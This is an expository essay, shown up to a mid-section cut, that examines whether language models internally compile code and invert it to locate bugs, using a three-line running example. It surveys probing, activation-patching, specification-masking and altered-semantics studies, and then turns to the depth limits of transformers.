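# Whether language models compile programs internally and can run them backwards

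## The claim and the terms it needs

Large language models can write computer programs, explain them and often find mistakes in them. How they do this internally is still an open question. One proposed answer is that a model reading a program translates it into an internal form, much as a compiler translates source code into something a machine can run. The model could then run that form forwards to predict the program's output, or backwards to work out the input from the output. Running it backwards from a wrong result would lead the model to the line where the program fails. Nobody seems to have published an argument for this whole claim. Researchers have argued for parts of it, with very different amounts of evidence, and the parts are easy to confuse because words like "compile" and "invert" appear in several of them with different meanings.

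A three-line program is enough to pin the words down:

```
y = x + 3
z = y * 2
return z - 1
```

On the input x = 4, the program sets y to 7 and z to 14, then returns 13. *Output prediction* is the task of stating this return value given the code and the input.

### Three ways to reach 13

The obvious way is to step through the lines, getting 7, then 14, then 13. This is *interpretation*, which means working through a program step by step on a particular input without first translating the whole program. Nothing carries over to the next input, so if x is 10, the work starts again at the first line and gives 13, then 26, then 25.

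*Compilation* happens before any input arrives. Algebra turns the three lines into 2(x + 3) − 1 = 2x + 5, and anyone who has that expression no longer needs the original. Compilation doesn't have to shorten the program, since a compiler that turned three lines of source code into three machine instructions would still be a compiler. Getting down to 2x + 5 takes optimisation, which the university course page *Compilers & Interpreters* (2026) defines as transforming code so that it performs the same task, or nearly the same, but is better in some way, usually faster. A model could therefore hold a compiled form that still has three steps, so failing to find a "2" and a "5" inside the model would not show that it hadn't compiled the program.

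The remaining way is *recognition*, in which the model answers from the code's resemblance to familiar code without working out what it does. Short arithmetic functions are common in training data, which may have included one close enough to this one, with an input of 4 and an output of 13.

All three routes give the same answer, so one correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Small edits help detect recognition. Changing the 3 in the first line to a 4 makes the program return 15, so a model that still answers 13 was relying on the resemblance. Renaming y and z doesn't change what the program does. Programmers call this a *semantics-preserving change*, and it should make no difference to a model that works the program out.

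Interpretation and compilation are harder to separate, partly because they overlap even in ordinary computing. Many interpreters first translate source code into an intermediate format and then step through that. In 1971 the computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura described a way to get from interpretation to compilation. An interpreter needs a program and an input. If all the work that depends only on the program is done in advance, what remains needs only the input and is in effect a compiled version of that program. We can therefore ask how much of the work that depends only on the program a language model has finished before it receives the input.

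### What a model does with the text

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits its text into *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words or symbols. One Llama model, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Transformers usually have 12 to 96 layers or more, according to *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). The vector at one token position after one layer is a *hidden state*. Each layer adds its results to the vector it receives, so the hidden state works as a running total.

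A *forward pass* is one run of the text through all the model's layers, and it produces a prediction of the next token. To write a longer reply, the software appends the predicted token to the text and runs the model again.

Tokens affect one another through *attention*. At each position i, the model computes a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. It then takes the dot product of qᵢ with the key kⱼ of each available position j, divides it by the square root of the number of entries in qᵢ, and converts the resulting scores into positive weights αᵢⱼ that add up to one. Position i receives the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ. A layer does this many times in parallel with different learned parameters.

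The sum runs only over j ≤ i, so a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. If a prompt gives the program before the input, nothing the model computes at the program's tokens can depend on the input. Whatever it works out there holds for every input, which is compilation in Futamura's sense. If the input comes first, the model can already hold a 7 by the end of the first line, and it may simply be interpreting the program as it goes. Experiments that look alike can therefore test different things, depending on whether the program or the input comes first.

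The software that runs a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. When a later token attends to the code, it draws on these stored vectors, which may be little more than a copy of the text or may hold the results of processing it. The claim that models compile programs has content only if it means the latter. A *compiled state* is an internal representation of a program, formed from its text, that the model can use without looking at the text again. One strict test is to block attention to the code's positions once the model has processed them, then check whether the later positions hold enough information for the model to use the program. The test is a little too strict, because a compiled state could be stored at the blocked positions and become inaccessible along with the text. Passing is therefore good evidence of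 a compiled state, but failing doesn't rule one out.

Models can also write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A model that writes "y is 7, so z is 14" has interpreted the program in its output, and later forward passes can use the 7 and the 14 from that text. This is useful, but it isn't evidence of compilation. The claim is about what happens inside the model, so the most informative experiments require the model to answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning.

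### Reading hidden states and changing them

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from hidden states. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) ran two open-weight models as coding agents, programs that edit code and run tests over many steps, on 1,231 software tasks and recorded their hidden states. They then trained logistic regressions to tell from a single hidden state whether, for instance, the current code passed its tests. The probes for full correctness reached an AUC of up to 0.83, where AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is guessing. When they shuffled the labels and trained again, the score fell to 0.50, which rules out the possibility that the probe was flexible enough to fit any labels.

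Shuffling does not rule out simpler explanations for a probe's success. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tries to predict from the prompt alone whether a model's code will work, and prompt length by itself predicts this better than random guessing. The paper therefore estimates how much of each number in the hidden state can be predicted from prompt length, and subtracts that amount before training the probe. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) is closer to the running example, because its probes looked for the final value of a variable in real Python code. On three of four models, the probes scored roughly three times chance when chance meant guessing from the whole vocabulary. They did no better than guessing among the values already visible in the prompt, which is right about 31% of the time, so they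 might have been detecting those visible values rather than a value the model had computed.

Even a clean probe result shows only that information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers make a *causal intervention*, in which they change a hidden state during a forward pass and watch the output. Lincroft and colleagues explain the most common kind, activation patching, with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The experimenter runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one hidden state replaced by the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that hidden state was enough to produce the change. Other interventions delete part of a hidden state. For example, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) removes the directions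 that a probe relies on and compares the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions.

To test whether a hidden state carries a program, the two runs in a swap should differ in both program and input. Suppose the donor run has the second line as z = y * 3 and the input 4, so that it returns 20. The recipient run has the original program and the input 5, and returns 15. If moving a hidden state from the donor to the recipient changes the answer to 20, the state carried the donor's finished answer. An answer of 23 would be evidence that the state carried the program, because 23 is what the donor's program returns on the recipient's input. *Latent Assembly* (Chen, Zhang and Feng, 2026) ran a swap of this type on small tables of people. The donor prompt asked for Alice's job, the recipient prompt asked for Bob's city, and the recipient's table had its own entry for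 Alice. After the swap, the model returned Alice's city from the recipient's table, every time on two models and 83% of the time on a third. The state had carried a pointer to a record, without an answer. This result is not about source code, but a claim that a state holds a compiled program would have to meet the same standard of evidence.

### Four claims in one

With these terms the claim comes apart into four:

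1. The model forms a compiled state. Once it has processed the three lines, it holds something equivalent to 2x + 5.
2. It uses that state to produce outputs. When the 4 arrives, the 13 comes out of the state, without another trip through the lines.
3. The state can be inverted. Given the output 13, the model can get from the same state to the input 4.
4. Inversion lets the model locate failures. When a program returns something wrong, working backwards leads the model to the line responsible.

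To invert a program normally means to infer its inputs from its outputs, so a model that goes from 4 to 13 is only executing the program forwards. Glück and Kawabe (2006), in *The Structure of a Program Inverter*, distinguish an inverse interpreter, which takes a program and an output and computes a possible input, from a program inverter, which takes only the program and generates a second program that computes inputs from outputs. Their inverter inverts each operation separately and reverses the order. For the running example, this gives add 1, halve, subtract 3, which takes 13 to 14, then 7, then 4. Most functions, as Morejon points out in *Parametric Inversion of Programs*, can produce the same output from several inputs, so the output alone doesn't determine the input. Pécseli (2012), in *Reverse Universal Resolving Algorithm and inverse driving*, defines an inverse interpreter as one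 that may return either one suitable input or all of them. Work on language models has adopted the same usage. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, test models on "forward and backward execution".

The four claims build on one another, because a model cannot use or invert a state it never formed. But evidence for an earlier claim does not necessarily support a later one.

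A network can form an internal state without using it. Chen and colleagues built pairs of small transformers with Tracr, a tool that compiles human-written programs into a network's weights. ("Compile" has a different sense here, because separate software translates the program before the network processes any text.) Both networks in a pair behaved identically and held the same intermediate value, but the later layers used that value in the first network and a duplicate stored elsewhere in the second. Changing the value redirected the output in all 64 cases in the first network and in none of 64 in the second, although a probe could have read the value in both. Trained models may show a similar gap. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that language models can encode the direction of cause and effect internally while their yes-or-no answers fail to express it. Correct outputs don't prove that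 a model has formed a compiled state either, since plain interpretation also produces correct outputs.

A state that lets a model run a program forwards may not let it run the program backwards. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard, even for someone who fully understands multiplication. Even for 2x + 5, a model with layers that double a number and add 5 would need training to produce other layers that subtract 5 and halve the result. A model can also find the right input without inverting the program, by running it forwards repeatedly. To find the input that gives 13, it can try 3 and get 11, try 5 and get 15, and then settle on 4.

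Finding a fault is yet another task. Knowing that the program needs an input of 5 to return 15 does not show which of its three lines is faulty. Plenty of debugging also involves no backward reasoning. A programmer who sees `<` where such loops usually have `<=` can point to the line at once, and a model that has processed millions of loops might do the same. Success at naming faulty lines, which researchers call *fault localisation*, is therefore weak evidence for inversion unless the experiment rules out this kind of recognition.

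### Who comes near the claim

The closest thing to a general statement of the claim is Monperrus's July 2026 research proposal, *Software Engineering in the Latent Space*. He proposes a five-year project at KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, on a "duality" between programs and the vectors they produce inside a model. Under this duality, a program maps to a hidden state, the hidden state can be decoded back into a program, and the geometry of these states faithfully captures what programs do. One consequence he wants to test is that programs with the same behaviour should have hidden states that are close together, or in some regular relation, however different their code looks. The three lines above and a bare `return 2*x + 5` would be a small example of such programs.

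His main example is a boundary check that has x < n where it should have x ≤ n. He suggests that the two versions coexist inside the model as weighted alternatives. A small numerical adjustment to the hidden state could shift it towards the correct version before the model writes any of the repair, and ordinary tests would then check the decoded result.

Monperrus presents this as a hypothesis. He calls faithfulness the project's central empirical question, and says the main risk is that the meaning of software turns out to be "decodable but causally unused", unstable from one model to another, or lost in decoding. A probing study from his group, by Silva and colleagues, supports decodability for a few properties, such as whether the code passes its tests, but it involved no interventions and so did not test whether the model uses them. The duality also differs from the claim about inversion,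 despite the similar vocabulary. The duality is between programs and vectors, whereas inverting a program means going from its outputs to its inputs. A model's vectors could be perfectly decodable into code even if the model were very bad at working out what input produced 13. In the boundary-check example, an outside optimiser adjusts the state, so the example would not show that the model finds bugs that way by itself.

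The phrase "compiled program state" comes from *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, an October 2026 paper by researchers at Simplex and their collaborators (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026). They report that the strongest coding models can still write a correct program after losing access to the task description. The models in their work mostly start from an English description and produce code, so this state supports writing a program. Whether a similar state supports running one is a separate question.

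## Whether models build a compiled form of a program

Four marks would distinguish a compiled state from a stored copy of the text, from step-by-step interpretation and from recognition:

1. It exists before the model sees an input.
2. It still works after the experimenter hides the source text.
3. Programs that do the same thing share it.
4. It follows the stated rules of the language, even when they are new to the model.

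Putting the code before its input guarantees the first mark, because the model's representations of earlier tokens can't depend on later ones. On its own, this mark is weak evidence of compilation, since even a bare copy of the tokens would have it.

Hiding the program's text as well makes the experiment a real test of compilation. An experimenter can put a fixed stretch of neutral words between the program and the input, and block attention to the program once the model has processed the program and the neutral words. The model then has to answer from the input and whatever information about the program it stored at the neutral words. It could still pass without compiling by copying the three lines there and interpreting the copy, but a long program and a short neutral stretch make that harder.

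Giving equivalent programs the same internal state is a less strict requirement for compilation than following the language's rules. Ordinary compilers often turn two equivalent programs into different machine code, and no procedure can recognise equivalence for every pair of programs. A model that gives `return 2*x + 5` a different state from the equivalent three-line program may therefore still have compiled both. But if a prompt says that + means subtraction, a compiler for that language has to produce a subtraction, no matter how often its builders have seen + used for addition.

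### Hiding the specification

Christensen and colleagues ran the most direct experiments on hidden text. Each of their prompts begins with a specification, such as a request for a Rust function that sums the digits of an integer. A formatting instruction, which they call the suffix, follows and is worded the same in every prompt. After the model processes the whole prompt, the researchers block attention to the words that name the task and the language, and the model writes its program without any written reasoning. Any information it still has about the task must come from the keys and values at the suffix, which it computed while the specification was visible.

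They screened 26 instruction-tuned models on 310 problems, with 31 tasks in each of ten languages, from Python and C to OCaml and Haskell. The tasks range from digit sums to counting the integers whose digits rise and then fall. Three have invented definitions, so a model can't solve the whole set from memory alone. A program counted as correct only if it passed six unit tests. The strongest coders kept a substantial part of their performance after the masking, and weaker models kept less of theirs.

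This is good evidence that some models carry a usable summary of a task forward, but a summary that helps a model write a program might not help it run one. To write the digit-sum function, a model has to retain something like "sum of digits, in Rust" and then work out the code as it writes, using the lines it has already written. It would have to carry out some computation on 407 to predict that the function returns 11.

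### Taking the state apart

To find out what the suffix holds, Christensen and colleagues describe a task by three choices: the function f, the language λ and the implementation strategy s, which in their tests is either iteration or recursion. They write Z for the keys and values at the suffix and propose that the choices contribute separately:

Z(f, λ, s) ≈ Z₀ + Z_F(f) + Z_L(λ) + Z_S(s)

Z₀ is the part common to all tasks. If the formula holds, subtracting the state for a digit sum in Java from the state for a digit product in Java leaves only Z_F(product) − Z_F(sum), because the other terms cancel. C, Go or Haskell should give roughly the same difference. The researchers average this difference over several languages, not including Ruby, and add it to the state from a prompt asking for a digit sum in Ruby. The model should then write a digit product in Ruby.

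This test, called *transport*, changes one choice and keeps the rest. *Installation* starts from a prompt that names a language but no function, and supplies the function through an edit. *Composition* starts from a prompt that names neither, and adds separately estimated edits for the function and the language.

The researchers ran the tests on the three models that had done best in the screen (two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B) and on RWKV-7, a recurrent network that keeps a fixed-size memory instead of attending to earlier tokens. Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code, served as a control. Most conditions had 36 trials, from four digit functions in nine languages. Python was never the recipient because the models write it by default. Function and language edits estimated from other contexts generally recovered most of the effect of edits estimated from the recipient's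 own context. Combining function and language edits worked well, but adding a strategy edit made success much rarer. Pythia showed no such effects, so the procedure doesn't produce them in every language model.

The donor and recipient prompts used the same wording, so an edit might only have swapped one context for a nearly identical one. The researchers repeated the tests with paraphrases, including phrasings that no donor had used. The edits still mostly worked, but less often, so some of the original success depended on wording. The drop was largest for edits estimated from the recipient's own context, and averaging over several phrasings seemed to reduce it.

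A harder version moved modifications of a function, such as doubling its result or squaring each digit first, from donors that differed from the recipient in function, language and wording. After the edit, RWKV-7 wrote the correct modified function in 111 of 160 cases, Qwen in 88, the smaller Gemma in 71 and the larger Gemma in 48. Random edits and edits for the wrong modification never produced it. Of RWKV-7's 49 failures, 48 visibly contained the intended modification in a program that computed the wrong thing. The parts of the state therefore do combine, but the model often puts a modification in the wrong place in the program, whereas in a compiled program that place would be fixed.

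These results could also reflect a well-organised memory of the request, since "product", "Ruby" and "recursive" are separate words in the prompt too. But in one case, when an "iteration" edit taken from Haskell was applied to a Java task, Gemma wrote Java in a Haskell-like style, using a stream and a reduction. A direct request for iteration in Java gave a different program. This suggests that the edit carried some information about how to do the computation, beyond the label "iteration".

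The choice of tasks makes the results look stronger than they otherwise would. The models could already write all four functions with the description hidden, and all four are simple operations on digits. The transport and composition rates describe what happens when a usable state exists, but give little information about how often one exists.

### States formed from code

In another experiment, Christensen and colleagues showed the model a program instead of a description, which is closer to the claim about reading code. The prompt contained a function in one language, followed by a 39-token instruction to write the same function using the same algorithm. The researchers either blocked attention to the example or moved the model's state at those 39 tokens into a prompt with no example. The prompt named the target language only after the instruction, so the model couldn't have been preparing,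 for example, a Rust version while it read a Go function.

The four algorithms again work on digits. Two are ordinary: counting the different digits in a number, and subtracting the smallest digit from the largest. The other two are made up, or "nonce", algorithms. One adds 1 to every digit before summing, so that 407 gives 14 where a plain digit sum gives 11. The other does the same but counts each distinct digit once. Adding up the published counts for the three models with attention gives:

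| Model | Ordinary algorithm correct, example hidden | Nonce algorithm correct, example hidden | Correct after moving the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 168 of 180 | 114 of 180 | 263 of 282 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 157 of 180 | 103 of 180 | 248 of 260 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 137 of 180 | 40 of 180 | 173 of 177 |

The last column looks nearly perfect because the researchers moved only states that had still worked after the hiding. For each model, they had also picked the algorithms that held up best under it. Still, without the example or the moved state, no model ever wrote the right function. These models form a state from a program's text and can use it without the text. That fits the definition of a compiled state if "use" includes rewriting the program in another language.

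In the transformers, the state is apparently not just a copy of the example. The larger Gemma reproduced the example word for word in 39 of 40 same-language trials when the example was in view and in none when it was hidden, yet 31 of its 40 programs in the hidden condition were correct. Christensen and colleagues conclude that the state is neither a copy nor a summary of the prompt. The results show that it isn't a copy, but they are weaker evidence that it isn't a summary, because anyone who remembered only "count the different digits" would also write a correct program in fresh wording. For RWKV-7, even the claim that the state isn't a copy fails. The model reproduced the example word for word in 35 of 40 trials from a transplanted state, so it may be carrying a compressed copy of the text.

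All three transformers lost the nonce algorithms more often than the ordinary ones when the example was removed, and Qwen lost most of them. When the researchers averaged the larger Gemma's states for the add-1 algorithm over several example programs, the model wrote a plain digit sum, without the "+ 1", in all ten target languages. Individual states had produced the correct algorithm in 42 of 50 cases. A conventional compiler treats an odd "+ 1" like any other instruction, but these states seem to preserve familiar algorithms more reliably than unfamiliar ones, which looks partly like recognition rather than compilation.

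### How much the architecture explains

The models that retained most in the screen were better coders, but they were also mostly newer, and they either mixed full attention with recurrent layers or layers that attend only to nearby tokens, or were recurrent throughout. A layer that attends only to nearby tokens can't directly access a specification far back in the prompt, so the tokens in between have to carry the information forward. Qwen3.6 has an additional advantage because its recurrent layers keep a running memory, and blocking attention to the description doesn't erase what that memory already holds from it. The researchers had to edit that memory separately in the transport tests.

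A toy experiment by Christensen and colleagues suggests how much this could matter. They generated sequences from three artificial "functions", each a different statistical pattern of symbols, and eight "languages", which determine the tokens that express the symbols. One function, for example, produces two random digits and then usually their sum modulo three. The researchers trained small transformers to predict the next token, then gave them a 36-token description followed by four blank tokens as the suffix. Some of the transformers could attend only to the current token and the previous seven, while others had dense attention, which covers the whole context.

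Both kinds of network came within about 0.0008 nats of the lowest possible loss (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But composition succeeded 99% of the time in the short-window networks and only 9% of the time in those with dense attention. The dense networks had little at the suffix to edit. Even with the correct prompt, they passed only 8% of trials once the description was masked. This shows that a network can predict very well without leaving a reusable state at the suffix. The short window plausibly caused the difference, though the short-window networks also had eight layers and the dense ones four.

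A model with full attention has little need to store what it can look up again. On Mistral-Small-3.2, suffix edits largely failed while the description was visible, because the model kept following the description. Masking the description made the edits work somewhat more often but ruined the model's coding. The researchers reasonably point out that such a model might hold a reusable representation elsewhere, for instance spread over the description and the code it has already written. Conversely, good retention may be due as much to a model's architecture as to its skill with programs.

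Training also matters. Pretrained models that had not yet been tuned to follow instructions lost more performance when the description was hidden, though they also needed a different style of prompt. The stored state has limited capacity. When the researchers added up to ten further instructions to a digit-sum request, Gemma-4-31B needed a longer suffix to hold them, and it more often re-read the text for instructions with little bearing on the computation. Christensen and colleagues conclude that for very complex programs the model combines its stored state with re-reading. This is probably also how models normally handle a long source file, because the text stays available to them.

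### States shared by equivalent programs

Translations are the easiest equivalent programs to collect, and several groups have looked for internal states that a model uses for both a program and its translation. North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, in *Beyond Syntax*, studied how three older models, LLaMa 2 7B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-J 6B, track variable types in Python, Java and Go. Each model had attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, that connected a variable's name to its declared type in all three languages, although the languages write declarations differently. Probes trained to read the type from one language's hidden states also worked on the other two, with accuracies between 0.72 and 1.00.

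When the researchers then switched off the shared heads, the probes' accuracy on languages they hadn't been trained on fell to between 0.20 and 0.75. Java probes still scored 0.85 or more on Java, which suggests that some type information specific to Java reaches the variable by another route. The researchers measured only the probes' accuracy, not whether the models' own predictions got worse, so the result doesn't establish that the models depend on the shared representation. Some of the transfer could also come from spelling, since the integer type is written `int` in all three languages.

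Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, partly answer that objection. They found type representations common to Java and Python, even in code that declares no types, and these partly survived the renaming of variables. A real compiler also records each variable's type early on, before it generates any instructions, so a model that does this performs one step of compilation. But representing x, y and z as integers is far less than representing that the program returns 2x + 5. North and colleagues leave to future work function scope and control structures, which are closer to the program's behaviour.

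Other studies compare whole algorithms. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports that middle-layer states stay similar when a program's variables are renamed or the same algorithm is written in a different language. Christensen and colleagues had their models write 20 programs in every language and found that, in the middle layers, the function accounted for more of the variation between states than the language did. They also trained models on nine Python examples of an invented algorithm. The capable models could then write it in some languages left out of the training, while Pythia learned it only in Python.

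The shared states still contain information about the programming language, though. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), probes could identify the language almost perfectly at nearly every layer of three models. This is consistent with the sharing, since the additive formula can include a language term as well as a function term, but it is evidence against the idea that a model converts all code into one neutral internal language and discards the original.

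A program and its translation usually have the same steps in the same order, often with the same names. If a model's states for the two are similar, that might reflect only their shared structure and not what they compute. A better test uses programs that reach the same result by different routes, such as the three lines and a bare `return 2*x + 5`, or a loop and the same steps written out one by one. Silva and colleagues recount a 2022 study in which Troshin and Chirkova found that code models represented syntax and identifiers well but captured little about whether two programs compute the same thing. Those models are far weaker than current ones, so the finding may not hold today and the test is worth running again.

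### Changing the rules of the language

The main evidence against compilation comes from experiments that change what a language's symbols mean. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PLSemanticsBench, a benchmark based on a small version of C with integers, assignments, conditions and loops. The model has to state the final value of every variable, and the prompt can include a complete set of formal rules for the language. The rules come in two notations. Small-step semantics breaks execution into small steps and needs 78 rules, with separate ones for evaluating the left side of an addition, evaluating the right side and adding the results. The K framework covers the same language in 36 coarser rules.

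The researchers alter the rules in two ways. Swapping exchanges the meanings of familiar operators, so that + subtracts and − adds, * divides and / multiplies. Under these rules, the running example with x = 5 sets y to 2 and z to 1, then returns 2 where the ordinary program returns 15. To get this right, a model has to follow the stated rules over the operators' usual meanings. The other alteration replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script and leaves the underlying operations alone. Models have hardly ever seen these letters, so they have no habitual reading to override.

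The table gives the percentage of 162 short, human-written programs for which a model got every final value right, with the rules in the small-step notation:

| Model | No rules given | Ordinary rules | Swapped operators | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, answering directly | 50 | 33 | 4 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, with chain of thought | 81 | 69 | 3 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
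| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

The bottom four models reason in text before they answer. Most models do far worse when the operators swap meanings. Unfamiliar symbols lower performance less, which suggests that the old meanings interfere and that the models are not simply unable to use a stated rule. Thimmaiah and colleagues also checked that the models could read the notation by having them match individual rules to English descriptions. Most were nearly perfect, even on the swapped rules. The errors with unfamiliar symbols were not just due to the symbols splitting into several tokens, since GPT-4o-mini did no better with symbols that took one token each.

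Notation still affects how well a model follows changed rules. QwQ handled swapped operators in 71% of programs with the coarser K rules, but in only 7% with the small-step rules, even though the operators had traded meanings in the same way both times. A fixed inability to override habit would not produce a gap that large, so part of the failure must come from the difficulty of keeping track of a long, detailed list of rules.

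Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest counterexample to the title's generalisation, but only on short programs. On randomly generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, its accuracy under the small-step rules was 69% with the ordinary meanings and 39% with the swapped ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini both date from 2025, so later models may well do better. Their successes also provide little evidence about compilation, because both models reason in text.

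Failure under swapped rules doesn't refute compilation either. Suppose a model does compile code into an internal program, using a translation from symbols to operations that it learned from billions of lines of ordinary code. If the prompt redefined + as subtraction, the model might still produce the internal form for addition, much as a C compiler would if the change were announced in a comment. It would fail the benchmark because it couldn't adjust its translation to a definition in the prompt, even though it had compiled the program under the usual rules. The benchmark can't show whether a model compiled anything, because its programs contain their own starting values. No input arrives after the code, so a model that interprets line by line and one that compiles first would get the same score.

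The wrong answers are more informative than the score, because a model that computes under the ordinary rules should answer 15 when the swapped rules give 2, and should make the corresponding mistake on program after program. A model that only matches familiar-looking code has no particular reason to be so consistent. In an October 2026 follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues asked models only whether a program would run or stop with an error, and which rule it would break. The models became worse at spotting division by zero when the operators were swapped. This hints that they were applying the ordinary rules, under which a division by zero written with * looks like a harmless multiplication.

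In that study, however, unfamiliar symbols reduced performance more than swapped ones on human-written programs, with median drops of 32 and 19 percentage points respectively. The task probably explains the reversal, because two of its five error types are a `break` or a `continue` outside a loop, and those words remain when operators are swapped but disappear when new symbols are used. The new symbols did reduce detection of keyword-dependent errors more, which suggests that the models had been finding some of these errors by recognizing the keywords.

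Models also revert to usual meanings outside this benchmark. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) describes models that return to the standard meaning of a logic gate after the prompt has redefined it. In the informal *LLM Benchmark 2026* (2026), 14 of 16 models failed to write an invented language, mainly by lapsing into Python. Those lapses resemble the larger Gemma's plain digit sum, which appeared when averaging blurred the unusual algorithm. In each case the model falls back on a familiar computation. This is compatible with an internal form built under the usual rules, but recognition would also produce it, and only the exact pattern of wrong outputs could distinguish the two.

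## How much of a program one forward pass can run

A compiled state is useful only if the model can run it. When a model has to answer immediately, it must run the program within its layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. In the three-line example, z needs y and y needs x, which makes a chain of three steps. A program with a thousand such lines has a chain of a thousand steps, but a typical transformer has only 12 to 96 layers. To get the right answer without recognising the program, the model has to shorten the chain.

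Putting the program before the input doesn't give the model any extra depth. At layer 10, the position that produces the answer can read only what the code's positions had computed by the end of layer 9. If an 80-layer model spends 60 layers working on the code, it has 20 left in which to apply the result to an input. Neutral words between the program and the input add storage space but no depth. (This reasoning covers attention. The recurrent layers in models such as Qwen3.6 also pass a memory from token to token within a single layer, so they need a separate analysis.)

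### What the theory rules out

Complexity theorists state the limit in terms of circuits. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. In the class NC¹, gates take only two inputs, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a logic with majority quantifiers can express everything a fixed-depth transformer computes (recounted in Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*). Their proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only logarithmically with the input's length. Everything that logic can express lies in TC⁰, so such a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰.

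Tracking five objects through a series of shuffles is harder. Barrington proved in 1986 that any problem in NC¹ can be converted into this one. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, as most complexity theorists believe, no transformer of fixed depth can track five objects through arbitrarily long sequences of shuffles. Tracking three objects is in TC⁰, so this limit doesn't apply.

These results describe what happens as programs grow without limit, so they don't establish whether an 80-layer model can run a particular 50-line program. The depth that shuffling requires also grows very slowly. A method that adds one level each time the number of steps doubles needs ten levels for 1,024 steps.

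Chain of thought gets around the limit because each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the length of the text. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) constructs a fixed-depth transformer that simulates a word RAM, an idealised computer whose memory holds words of w bits. The transformer writes 2Kw + 3K + 1 tokens for each step that changes K blocks of memory, so a step that changes one 32-bit block takes 68 tokens.

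### Merging steps in a tree

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined how trained transformers handle the shuffling problem. In Python, a four-step version with three variables looks like this:

```
a, b, c = b, a, c
a, b, c = a, c, b
a, b, c = c, b, a
a, b, c = b, c, a
```

Each line reads all three old values before it assigns the new ones. If the variables start as 1, 2, 3, they become 2, 1, 3, then 2, 3, 1, then 1, 3, 2 and finally 3, 2, 1. Running the lines one after another like this is interpretation, and here it takes four sequential steps.

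The lines can also be combined before the starting values are known. The first two together do the same as `a, b, c = b, c, a`, and the last two the same as `a, b, c = b, a, c`. Merging those gives `a, b, c = c, b, a`, which swaps a and c. The two first-level merges can happen at the same time, so the whole job takes two levels instead of four steps.

Li and colleagues call this the *associative algorithm*, because it relies on the fact that the grouping of the steps doesn't matter. With aₜ for the step at position t and hₜ,ₗ for what the network holds there after level l, the rule is

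hₜ,ₗ = hₛ,ₗ₋₁ hₜ,ₗ₋₁, where s = t − 2ˡ⁻¹

Each position merges its own stretch of steps with the stretch just before it. After l levels it covers the last 2ˡ steps, or all of them if there are fewer. For the four lines, writing only the right-hand side of each merged assignment, this gives:

| Level | At line 1 | At line 2 | At line 3 | At line 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bac | acb | cba | bca |
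| 1 | bac | bca (lines 1–2) | bca (lines 2–3) | bac (lines 3–4) |
| 2 | bac | bca (lines 1–2) | acb (lines 1–3) | cba (lines 1–4) |

The final `cba` is a compiled program in the strict sense, because it contains no input values and works for every input. For example, it turns 5, 8, 9 into 9, 8, 5 in one further step. Even the entry for lines 3–4 is a small compiled program, since it doesn't depend on what the variables hold when line 3 begins. Li and colleagues point out that a network that works this way encodes maps from initial to final states rather than the states themselves.

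The second method they found, the *parity-associative algorithm*, first finds the parity of the shuffle. Any shuffle is equivalent to a series of two-way swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. In the example, the first three lines are one swap each and the last is equivalent to two, so the total is five, which is odd. Only three of the six possible orders of three objects are odd, so this rules out half the answers. Finding the parity only requires counting the odd steps, which attention can do in a fixed number of layers. The network then uses a tree of merges to choose among the remaining orders.

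### Evidence from trained networks

The researchers generated a million sequences of 100 shuffles for three objects and another million for five. They used 90% of each set to train GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the order of the objects after every shuffle. They then patched hidden states from one sequence into another that differed only in its first shuffle. If a network combines the shuffles in a tree, information about the first shuffle should move towards the end of the sequence in jumps that double in length with each level. Patching the early positions at a deep layer should then have no effect, because the information has already moved to later positions.

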